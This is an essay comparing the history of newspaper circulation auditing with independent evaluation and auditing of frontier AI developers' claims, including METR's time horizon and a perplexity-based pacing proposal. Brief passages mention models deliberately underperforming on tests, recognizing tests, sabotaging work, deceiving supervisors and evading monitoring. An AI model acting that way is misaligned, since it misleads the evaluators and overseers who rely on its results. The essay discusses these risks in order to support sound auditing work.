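# Lessons from circulation auditing for independent AI evaluation organizations

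## Why advertisers created circulation auditors, and the comparable problem in AI

A circulation audit is an independent check of how many copies a newspaper or magazine distributes. North American publishers have submitted to such checks since 1914, when advertisers, advertising agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC). The bureau set common rules for counting copies and sent auditors to compare publishers' figures with their records. It became the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) in 2012. About three dozen similar organizations have formed around the world.

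The companies that build the most capable AI systems now make claims about what their models can do, how well the safeguards resist misuse, and how securely the models are guarded against theft. Outsiders find these claims just as hard to check. A few non-profits, firms and government institutes test some of them, but none of these organizations yet holds the position in AI that ABC came to hold in advertising. Anyone who wants to build such a body, or to decide whether to believe one, can learn a good deal from how the circulation auditors worked.

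### How circulation set the price of an advertisement

A publication's circulation is the average number of copies it distributes per issue, counted under stated rules. Publishers charged for advertising space at a rate per thousand copies.

Suppose a magazine charges $20 per thousand copies for a full page and claims a circulation of 500,000. The advertiser pays 500 × $20, or $10,000. If the magazine really distributes 400,000 copies, the page is worth 400 × $20, or $8,000, at the agreed rate. The advertiser has overpaid by $2,000 and effectively paid $25 per thousand. The publisher spends nothing on paper, ink or postage for the missing 100,000 copies, so the whole $2,000 is profit, and every other advertiser in the issue also overpays.

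Most advertisers had little chance of noticing an inflated circulation figure from their sales. *The Story of Advertising* (Wood, 1958) quotes George P. Rowell, the best-known American advertising agent of the nineteenth century, who admitted that "the advertiser cannot tell whether a particular advertisement pays him or not". Mail-order firms were the exception. P. C. Sherman, who sold safety razors by post, told the trade journal *Printers' Ink* (1906) that his firm put a coded return address in each advertisement and counted the orders that came back. Larger advertisements with a stronger sales pitch cut the cost of an order from $1.08 to about 30 cents, and Sherman dropped the magazines that did not pay. A company selling soap or breakfast cereal through grocers could not trace sales to advertisements this way, so it bought advertising based on circulation and relied on figures from publishers,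 who gained by inflating them.

Honest publishers suffered too. A second magazine that distributes 400,000 copies and says so would earn $8,000 for a page, while its competitor, which distributes the same number but claims 500,000, would earn $10,000. If advertisers grew suspicious and cut every claim by a fifth, they would credit the liar with 400,000 copies, the correct number, and pay it $8,000. They would credit the honest publisher with only 320,000 and pay it $6,400. A truthful publisher in such a market either starts to exaggerate or looks for someone whose word advertisers will accept, which is why a scheme begun by angry advertisers could also attract publishers.

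### Attempts before 1914

In 1847 the New York Tribune challenged its rival the New York Herald over circulation. In a letter to readers for the fortieth anniversary of the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC), Time called this probably the first attempt at an impartial audit. At best, such a challenge could establish how two papers' circulations compared at one moment. It gave other papers no rule to follow, and it didn't help an advertiser choose between a weekly in Boston and another in Philadelphia.

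Rowell's *American Newspaper Directory*, first issued in 1869, was by Wood's account the first attempt to list every newspaper in the United States with an accurate estimate of its circulation. Most publishers had avoided giving a figure, and those who gave one almost always exaggerated. Publishers complained bitterly that Rowell estimated their circulation too low and threatened libel suits about once a week, but none sued.

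The directory had two weaknesses that are familiar today. First, Rowell had no means of inspecting thousands of papers. An early edition of *Geo. P. Rowell and Co.'s American newspaper directory* promised "a statement or estimate of the average number of copies printed". Under the terms that Printers' Ink carried in 1906, the editors accepted a publisher's own figures as a statement if the publisher listed the date of each issue and the number of complete copies printed, then added up the copies and divided by the number of issues. This tested only the form of the statement. It caught publishers who were careless or would not put details on paper, but a publisher willing to invent one total could invent fifty-two weekly figures. Second, the average covered copies printed, whether or not anybody bought them.

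The other weakness was that Rowell, who listed papers for free, sold advertising in the directory to the same publishers whose circulation it rated. By 1901 the book carried 1,221 pages of advertisements, and in 1906 a full page cost $50, or $100 beside the paper's own entry. Wood found no connection between buying a page and getting a good rating, but many publishers believed there was one and thought it wiser to buy. Rowell also made his living by buying newspaper space in bulk and reselling it to advertisers. Readers of the directory had no way to know whether its ratings were honest, even if all of them were.

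The advertisers then tried to check circulation themselves. In December 1899 about two dozen manufacturers met in New York and adopted the articles of the Association of American Advertisers. Well over a dozen others, including Eastman Kodak, Procter & Gamble and Colgate, had indicated that they would join. The Billboard's *Association of American Advertisers Meet* (1900) printed the articles in full. The main reason for the first meeting was to audit newspaper and magazine circulation, and the association later employed examiners. In 1906 the Woman's Magazine of St. Louis bought the front page of Printers' Ink to announce that those examiners, a committee of leading citizens and the post office's receipts had all confirmed its circulation of more than 1.5 million.

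The articles largely explain why this did not settle the matter, though part of the explanation is inference. Only manufacturers could join. Publishers had no vote and had not agreed to open their books, so an examiner needed the publisher's consent, which a publisher with an embarrassing figure had good reason to withhold. Dues were $100 a year, so about forty firms would have contributed $4,000 a year to check a national press. The association had also taken on postal rates, freight charges, customs abuses, trademarks and the quality of poster advertising, which left less time and money for circulation. An examiner who reports to a seller also has little control over what the seller claims on the basis of the report. In the Woman's Magazine advertisement, the publisher went straight from the number of copies to "nearly eight million consumers", a readership that no count of copies could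 establish.

Perhaps the best evidence is what the association did next. In 1913 it helped to organize a new body for the job.

By then Congress had tried a different method, a 1912 law requiring daily newspapers to file sworn statements of their average paid circulation with the federal government. The oath made a false figure riskier for the person who signed it, and the common requirement made rival papers' figures easier to compare. The Standard (1919), a Utah daily, compared its own average of 7,842 with the averages its competitor, the Examiner, had sworn to, which were 4,731 in October 1913 and 5,310 six years later. But the figures still came from the publishers, and an advertiser could not tell from a single average how a paper had won its readers or where they lived. Magazines, which carried much of the national advertising, did not have to state a circulation at all. The oath did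 not end the quarrelling either. The Standard followed its comparison with a promise to expose the Examiner's "methods" on another page. Advertisers evidently did not think sworn statements were enough, because they set up two auditing bureaus within about a year of the law.

### The founding of the Audit Bureau of Circulations

ABC began as two separate bureaus. The Association of National Advertising Managers set up a Bureau of Verified Circulations in New York, and the older Association of American Advertisers founded the Advertising Audit Association farther west. The two agreed to combine and held their first joint convention in Chicago on 20 May 1914, which ABC treats as its founding date. Whatever the founders' motives were, a single auditor had clear advantages. With two rivals, publishers could have chosen the more lenient one, and advertisers would have had to reconcile two sets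 of figures.

*Accountability for the World of Media, from 1914 to 2014 and Beyond* (Lavery, 2014) reports that about 600 advertisers, agencies and publishers from the United States and Canada joined at the start. A year later there were 1,000 members, and the publishers among them had a combined circulation of more than 64 million. By 1954 there were 3,600 members, and circulation had passed 300 million.

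The important change from 1899 was that publishers, who sold the advertising space, were now members. A publisher who joined agreed to the bureau's rules and inspections, and in exchange got a circulation figure that buyers would believe. Advertisers and agencies also joined and held seats on the board, so that publishers could not write their own rules.

A wider campaign for honest advertising partly explains the timing. Advertising clubs had adopted "Truth in Advertising" as a slogan in 1911, and Printers' Ink had published a model law against false advertisements that thirty-seven states eventually enacted in some form. In 1914 the newspaper division of the national federation of advertising clubs declared that publishers had a duty to sell space on the basis of proved circulation. Wood describes these reforms as a mixture of idealism and fear for the trade's livelihood. Print's competitors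 were already using doubts about print to sell their own advertising. In 1900 The Billboard, which represented the poster business, had assured readers that for a poster advertiser "padding is impossible".

Much of the praise for the bureau's early work comes from interested parties. Lavery was AAM's president and was writing for its centenary. Advertising & Selling (1920) said that six years earlier the advertiser "was gambling and he knew it", and that an ABC report was now a certificate from "an impartial weighmaster", but the magazine was an ABC member promoting its own advertising space. Wood, who had less of a stake, also concluded that 1914 was the first time an advertiser could get an actual, verified count. The bureau's growth shows that buyers wanted audited figures and that publishers thought it worth submitting to audits to get them, but not that the figures were right. In 2004,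 several large newspapers turned out to have deceived the bureau for years.

### The claims AI developers make, and who relies on them

An AI developer is in a similar position to a publisher in 1900. It holds the records and benefits if outsiders believe its most favorable account of them.

Some of an AI developer's claims concern capability, such as a model's score on a programming or mathematics test, or the length of a job it can finish unaided. Customers can check part of this by using the product, as Sherman checked magazines by counting razors. Claims about safety and security are harder to check, because a customer could use the product every day for a year and learn almost nothing about whether they are true. For example, a developer may state that its safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, that a model does not pursue goals its users never gave it, that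 outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or that staff ran every test its safety policy requires before a release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check developers' claims. A hospital or government department has to decide whether to adopt a system, and an insurer has to decide whether to cover the damage it might do. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm altogether. The paper also describes the same problem that honest publishers faced, now among AI developers. A careful developer pays for safety work, a less careful one makes similar claims at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

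Five organizations come up again and again in discussions of who should do the checking, and they do rather different jobs.

METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI agents can do, especially on long technical tasks. It has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work they were given. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Apollo Research, founded in London, mainly studies whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them.

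Two of the five are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Their tests found safety problems that the developers fixed before releasing the models, which is about the best evidence so far that outside checking has any effect. Neither institute is a general auditor of the companies whose models it tests.

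The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the newest of these organizations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make auditing of leading developers "effective and universal", and says "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly", though its name could suggest otherwise. It drafts standards, builds tools and runs pilot audits to show that such auditing is possible. It resembles the people who were calling for a circulation auditing bureau in 1913 more than the bureau itself.

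Most of this checking happens on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any paying customer gets. The few with more access worked under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers could substantially influence a test's timing, its scope and whether it was published. Participation was voluntary and came mainly from a handful of companies. System cards, the published summaries that accompany new models, sometimes cited outside evaluators without naming them. A reader of such a card is in roughly the same position as a reader of the Woman's Magazine advertisement, who knew that someone had examined something but had to rely on the seller's description of it.

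### Evaluation, audit and accreditation

People use these three words loosely, and an organization that offers one of them can easily get credit for another.

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. For example, a team might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and record how many it completes. Brundage and colleagues also use the term for the study of a company's practices. They discuss evaluation alongside verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used to train a model.

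An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified outsider, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, does not yet exist.

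In accreditation, a body examines the auditor or measurer itself and approves its methods and competence. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit company accounts. Advertising adopted the same arrangement through broadcasting, where the industry set up a council to inspect the companies that produced audience ratings.

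A print example shows the difference between evaluation, auditing and accreditation. Counting copies in the pressroom is the equivalent of an evaluation. That count could be perfect even if the publisher's circulation statement for six months is false. An auditor tests the statement against paper purchases, subscription payments and returned copies. An accreditor inspects the auditor's procedures and decides whether advertisers should trust them.

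Brundage and colleagues want audits for two main purposes: to make AI safer, by bringing in people who do not share the company's assumptions or its hurry to release, and to let customers and investors proceed with more confidence. ABC had to serve only the second, and the two can require different kinds of audit. A company choosing office software may be content with a light check that separates serious vendors from careless ones. A government worried about a catastrophic misuse needs an auditor that can rule out deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible. Like the histories of ABC, the proposal has authors with a stake in the subject. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI helped write it, and their organizations would gain from more audits. This is a reason to check their argument against older cases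 rather than to dismiss it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

AI and print advertising are most alike in how their markets work. In both, the seller holds evidence the buyer cannot see, sellers can profit by exaggerating, and honest sellers suffer because buyers distrust all of them. Advertisers found that directories, sworn statements, buyers' associations and challenges from rival publishers each left some of these problems unsolved.

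AI capability is harder to measure than circulation. Two people who count the same pile of copies under the same rule should get the same number, and paper bills and postage receipts provide further evidence of the print run. But an AI model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more time, so a failed test doesn't set a firm upper limit on what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues list further problems: the results of adversarial testing depend on the testers' skill, test questions leak into training data, a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests, and a model may deliberately perform below its real ability.

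An ABC figure described copies already distributed, whereas a safety claim is largely about what will happen when millions of people use a system, including rare events that have not occurred yet. The system also keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The direction of a false claim is also harder to predict in AI than in publishing. A publisher selling advertising space wanted to report a higher circulation. An AI developer may want customers to think a model is highly capable and regulators to think it incapable of anything dangerous, and both claims can concern the same skill.

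Still, auditors can count or look up some of what AI developers claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, whether a promised test took place and on which version of the model, and who approved a release and what they had read beforehand. Checking these claims is close to what ABC's staff did with a publisher's ledgers, so lessons from circulation auditing should carry over with little change, though they apply much less well to judging whether a model is safe.

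The other great difference is who gets hurt. In the example above, the advertiser lost $2,000 of its own money and had reason to suspect the loss. Advertisers as a group could refuse to buy from publishers who would not submit to an audit, so self-interest was enough for them to create a bureau. If an AI developer overstates the strength of its safeguards and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the the people hurt are patients who bought nothing from the developer. They have no contract to cancel and no association of buyers to join. The developer's paying customers may lose nothing, and some might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer requests.

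Pressure from buyers can therefore produce an auditor that protects buyers. To protect everyone else, Brundage and colleagues look to government. Private auditors would do most of the auditing, while public authorities would set minimum standards for their independence and competence and punish negligent audits. ABC's founders could gather everyone who stood to lose money from a false circulation figure in one convention hall in Chicago. The people who stand to lose from a false claim about AI safety are too numerous to gather in one place, and most of them would have no reason to think they should attend such a meeting.

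## Defining what is counted

An auditor can certify a circulation figure only under a definition of what counts as a copy sold. A newspaper's total for a given day depends on whether it includes the copy that a hotel left outside a guest's door, the one that a barber keeps for customers, and the one that a subscriber opened on a phone after reading the same news on paper. Two auditors who settle these questions differently will certify different totals even if both count correctly.

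Rowell's directory had counted printed copies. ABC's rules came to depend on the definition of "paid", which the bureau has changed a great deal.

### What counts as a paid newspaper

The current American definition takes up a few lines of the Alliance for Audited Media's *2025 Bylaws and Rules* (2025), a book of more than ninety pages. A newspaper counts as paid circulation if the sale meets four conditions:

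- The purchaser paid for it individually and did not mean to resell it.
- The price was at least one cent, per copy or per subscription.
- That price was "net of all other considerations", meaning that the value of anything bundled with the newspaper comes off first.
- Buying the newspaper was the main purpose of the transaction.

AAM explains the bundling condition with the example of a subscription that comes with free movie tickets worth $6. AAM treats the first $6 that the reader pays as the price of the tickets, so the subscription counts only if the reader pays at least $6.01. Similarly, two newspapers that sell for $1 each must cost at least $1.01 together for both to count. Without such a rule, a publisher could attach a $2 gift to a $1 newspaper and count each copy as a sale, even though it was in effect paying people to take the newspaper.

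Read literally, the price condition lets a publisher count a year of daily papers sold for one cent in total. AAM's reports are not allowed to show how much cash a publisher took in from subscriptions, so an advertiser can't use them to work out what the average subscriber paid. Publishers may also leave out of their average circulation up to ten days a year on which circulation differed by at least 5% from the same weekday a week earlier. AAM gives the example of a Thursday when circulation fell to 100,000 from 107,000 the week before. The full report lists the omitted days separately, but an advertiser who sees only the headline average can't tell that any were left out.

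Copies that fail these tests may still count as "qualified" circulation. This category covers newspapers that a publisher delivers free to homes, if it can document the delivery, and copies for schools, employees, hospitals, restaurants and airlines. AAM reports how many copies went to such places but draws no conclusion about what happened to them there. Newspapers that an employer buys for its staff, or a hotel for its guests, count as paid but appear on a separate line.

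"Verified" circulation is close to the weakest category, though its name makes it sound like the strongest. AAM now defines it only for magazines, as copies for waiting rooms, hotel rooms and aircraft, or for named people who may like the magazine but have not paid for it. For newspapers, the word still appears in one publicity rule, which bars a newspaper from comparing its own total circulation with a rival's paid circulation.

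### From half price to one cent

Until about 2001, ABC counted a newspaper copy as paid only if the buyer had paid at least half the basic price, the price at which anyone can buy the paper at any time. WARC, a marketing information service, reported that the bureau's thirty-two directors preliminarily approved lowering the threshold to one quarter after more than two years of discussion. The change took effect on 1 April, probably in 2001, and Adweek said it gave publishers more flexibility to count discounted copies.

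In return, advertisers got a rule requiring publishers to disclose how many copies they had sold for between a quarter and half of the basic price, as WARC reported when the board gave its final approval. A hotel copy counted as paid only if it met the price test and the guest had either asked for it or could see it on the bill. Matthew Spahn, the incoming chairman, said the hotel rule would reflect a publication's "degree of wantedness". Advertisers cared about price for the same reason, since a person who has paid for a newspaper is more likely to open it.

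On 1 April 2009 the threshold dropped again, from a quarter of the basic price to one cent. ABC said this would reduce its auditing costs and give publishers more freedom in pricing and marketing. The saving is plausible, since auditors now only had to establish that each subscriber paid something, rather than compare the payment with the basic price. Reported circulation rose sharply at some papers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported 511 electronic editions in 2008 and 23,132 a year later. Its print customers could add the electronic edition for 50 cents a week, which had been too little to qualify under the old rule.

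A made-up example shows how much the threshold matters. A newspaper with a basic price of $1 sells 70,000 copies at full price, 10,000 at 60 cents, 15,000 at 30 cents and 5,000 at five cents. Its paid circulation is 80,000 under the half-price rule, 95,000 under the quarter-price rule and 100,000 under the one-cent rule, so the same sales produce a figure 25% higher under the loosest rule than under the strictest.

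More changes followed on 1 October 2010. ABC created a "verified" category for American newspapers, which included free copies, according to *US ABC rules change for 'greater transparency'* on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. Publishers could also add "branded editions", products they issued under a different name, to their total average circulation, and could count one subscriber for both print and digital, according to the same site's *ABC announces rule changes for US newspaper circulations*. The following month, the board agreed to let weekly papers qualify for membership with only half of their distribution paid, down from 70%, according to the Audit Bureau of Circulations' *ABC Broadens Standards for Newspaper Membership, Finalizes U.S. Newspaper Rule Changes* (2010).

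In *ABC Board Approves U.S. Newspaper Rule Changes*, from July 2010, the Audit Bureau of Circulations presented these changes as an adaptation to newspapers that were starting to sell print and digital together and to reach readers through apps and e-readers. The old test did fit that market badly. If a household pays one price for a printed Sunday paper and a week of digital access, nobody can say what fraction of the basic price it paid for Wednesday's digital access.

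*Newsosaur*, a blog about the newspaper business, took the opposite view. After the 2009 change, its *Newspaper circ stats* (2009) described a paper whose circulation collapsed when it cut back on discounts, while a competitor that kept discounting looked comparatively healthy. Both had followed the rules, which the blog said publishers had set for themselves. Advertisers also sit on the board, and the next section covers who votes. A year later, Newsosaur (2010) conceded that there were good reasons for many of the changes but warned that they would make it almost impossible to compare circulation in March 2011 with March 2010. Newspaper readership was falling steeply at the time, so publishers had an obvious interest in making the two years hard to compare.

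Both readings are partly right. ABC did tighten some rules as it loosened others, and in 2010 it moved heavily discounted copies sold to sponsors out of the paid category. But those copies could stay in the headline total, and after the minimum price dropped to one cent, advertisers could learn much less from the word "paid". Publishers who relied on discounts gained most, and those who had stopped discounting lost ground to them, much as honest publishers had lost ground before 1914. ABC could have had the flexibility and kept its figures comparable by requiring every publisher to report under both the old and new definitions for a year or two.

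An outdated definition can also make a figure too low. Poynter (2021), an American journalism institute, reported that large newspapers' own counts of digital subscribers did not match AAM's. A study using AAM's figures from autumn 2020 listed 15,826 digital subscribers for the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, while its editor put the current total above 50,000. AAM had written many of its digital rules a decade earlier, for subscriptions that came with a printed paper, and many papers skipped the optional digital audit.

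### The Wall Street Journal Europe's one-cent copies

In the British newspaper trade, "bulks" are copies that a publisher sells cheaply in quantity to a business, which gives them away. ABC UK classed them as paid. In October 2011 the Guardian published an investigation of the Wall Street Journal Europe, which depended on bulks.

According to the Guardian's account, as summarized by Poynter (2011), companies had sponsored seminars for university students since January 2008 and had received publicity in the *Wall Street Journal Europe*. They paid for the publicity by buying copies for the students at no more than five cents each. These copies made up 41% of the paper's daily sales. One sponsor, the Dutch firm Executive Learning Partnership, took 12,000 copies a day at one euro cent apiece, a figure repeated in iMediaEthics' *Wall Street Journal Europe Publisher Resigns after Ethics Violation*.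 The order therefore cost €120 a day and accounted for about 16% of the paper's circulation.

By autumn 2010 the Dutch firm had complained that the newspaper had not kept its side of the deal and threatened to withhold a payment of €15,000. Without that money the newspaper could not record the sales. The Guardian reported that Andrew Langhoff, the publisher, then arranged for the newspaper's own money to reach the firm through other companies, so that the firm could pay for the copies.

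Poynter (2011) noted the next day that The Wall Street Journal's own reporters had confirmed that payments went through intermediaries. Nick Van Heck, a partner in the Dutch firm, said the firm had done work for the money, though he was surprised when the newspaper asked him to send his invoices to other organizations. The newspaper had also run two articles featuring the firm. Langhoff resigned over what Dow Jones, the paper's owner, called a perceived breach of editorial integrity.

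ABC UK reported on its investigation in January 2012, in a statement that Press Gazette printed in *ABC* (2012). The rules required a net price of at least one cent. ABC UK described the payment arrangements as "complex and at times circuitous" but found no clear evidence that the copies broke its standards. The Wall Street Journal Europe took this to mean that the circulation was "valid", a stronger conclusion than ABC UK had stated.

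The rules plainly allowed a publisher to sell thousands of newspapers for a cent each to a company that gave them away, and to report them as paid. Whether the rules also allowed the scheme's payments back to the buyer depends on what the publisher got in return. If the Dutch firm did work worth the money, it had paid a cent per copy. If the payments were really a refund, the net price was below zero and the copies should not have counted. The articles about the sponsor were a matter of editorial ethics, which circulation rules don't cover.

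The definition mattered more than the side deal. Of the newspaper's average circulation of 74,800, slightly over 46,000 copies were bulk sales of some kind, and fewer than 29,000 were bought in the ordinary way. In the United States, where ABC had changed its rules the previous autumn, a copy sold to a sponsor on such terms would have counted as "verified" rather than paid. It would not count as paid under AAM's 2025 rule either, because the student did not buy it and the sponsor wanted publicity.

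ABC UK began a review of its standards after the case but did not abolish bulks. Its published rules for national newspapers (*National Newspapers*) still include paid multiple copies, with caps that depend on where the copies go. Publishers have been able to exceed a cap since 2018 by showing evidence of demand, and to include free pick-up copies in their totals since February 2020.

### Writing an AI claim that someone can check

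Most public claims about AI models are vaguer than a claim about paid circulation. Suppose a developer announces that its model can solve 30% of a set of professional hacking exercises. An auditor cannot confirm or refute this without knowing which exercises the developer used and how it ran them. The table shows one way to specify these details, using invented entries.

| What to fix | An entry that an auditor could check |
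|---|---|
| Model version | The build of 3 November, with its safeguards against hacking requests switched off |
| Tools | A command line and a connection to the target machines, but no wider internet access |
| Number of attempts | One per exercise, lasting at most eight hours |
| Effort to draw out ability | Two engineers spent three weeks improving the instructions and the software around the model |
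| Scoring rule | The model must retrieve a hidden file, and a person checks each success for shortcuts |

Changing one row can change the result drastically. If the model has a 30% chance of solving any exercise on each attempt, and attempts are independent, it will score about 30% with one attempt per exercise. If the testers allow ten attempts and accept any success, the chance of solving an exercise is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. If they require all ten attempts to succeed, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million.

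All three figures describe the same model. A regulator should consider a criminal who can try ten times and loses nothing by failing, so it needs the 97% figure. A bank that wants the model to test its defenses unattended will care about the stricter figures. If a developer can choose the number of attempts after seeing the results, it can give each audience the answer that audience wants.

The row on effort is the hardest to record. An auditor can look up the number of attempts in a log, but three weeks by skilled engineers may draw out much more of a model's ability than three weeks by novices. If a test is meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, weak effort produces a reassuring result. The auditor should at least record who did the work, how long they had, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

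### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is one of the better-specified measures of AI ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In its original method, METR fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time and read off where it crossed 50%. A model that completes nearly every ten-minute task, about half of the four-hour tasks and hardly any of the forty-hour tasks has a time horizon of around four hours. The four hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model might need only minutes.

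METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR's own report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

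A model that succeeds half the time at four-hour tasks is not a substitute for an employee who nearly always succeeds. A 50% average could mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. A customer with one particular job would want to know which. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a horizon at 99% reliability because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other, but that is an extrapolation.

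Scoring matters as much as reliability. A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any colleague. METR found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole rather than with an automatic check.

The choice of tasks also limits the measure. The November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at it than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The human completion times for the longest new tasks are estimates.

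METR states these limits openly, but MIT Technology Review said that people had often misread METR's original chart. A buyer who hears only that a model has a four-hour horizon does not learn the conditions behind that figure, just as an advertiser who heard "74,800" did not learn about the students. METR has also changed its set of tasks, so anyone comparing an old model with a new one should check that both were tested on the same set.

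### The dispute over perplexity

Developers now also disagree about which measure should decide when they slow down. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as a series of tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

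loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

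Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the core of OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Nobody knows what these capabilities will be, so existing tests may miss them. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognizing tests. Developers would therefore agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One way to get there would be to find a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

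OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this would show competitors where the company stood. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and because, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out, it has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

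Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the most fundamental being that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported the comparisons behind this argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

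Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would escape such a limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). By that estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies, particularly if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into other methods.

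Kaplan's remaining objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that the measure can be gamed and give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly. Kaplan also expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic says it has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

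Pachocki's proposal anticipated part of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties it named: comparing figures between companies, the gap between perplexity and tests that anyone can act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low the loss can go. They concluded that a limit would do some good but that better options exist. They also thought perplexity was harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

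An auditor could make companies' loss figures comparable, a problem much like counting copies. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference. The companies would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's published figures come from predicting its own code. Anthropic would reach a carelessly defined limit sooner, so it has a stake in its objections, but that does not change the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3.

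Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the measurement can't capture the effects of that training, whatever unit they use. Kaplan therefore wants to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer than perplexity to what a limit is meant to control, but they are much harder to define, and two companies that reported them today would probably measure different things.

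## Choosing who governs the auditor

In circulation auditing, boards and committees drawn from the trade mostly decide what counts as a paid copy and what to do about a publisher who breaks the rule. Buyers have a narrow majority on AAM's board. In Norway, publishers wrote the rules, and for twenty years the state owned a third of the company that checked the figures.

### AAM's board and its votes

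Under the Alliance for Audited Media's 2025 bylaws, advertisers and agencies elect 18 of the 35 voting directors and publishers elect 17. Newspapers have six of the publishers' seats, business and farm publications five, and magazines four. The last two go to a Canadian periodical publisher and a company that delivers publications for others. Members may nominate candidates only within their own division (Alliance for Audited Media, 2025), so publishers can't fill the advertisers' and agencies' seats with friendly candidates.

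Directors serve three-year terms without pay and must work for a member. A director who loses that job has at most six months to find another in the same part of the trade. The board may add up to three outside advisers, but they cannot vote.

The chair of the Alliance for Audited Media's board must come from an advertiser or an agency. *AAM Appoints Publicis Media’s Brenda White as Board of Directors Chairperson* (2025) announced the most recent choice, White, an agency executive who had been a director since 2008. The bylaws limit a chair to two consecutive one-year terms, yet White's predecessor had held the post since 2020. The limit may have been new, or the board may have waived it.

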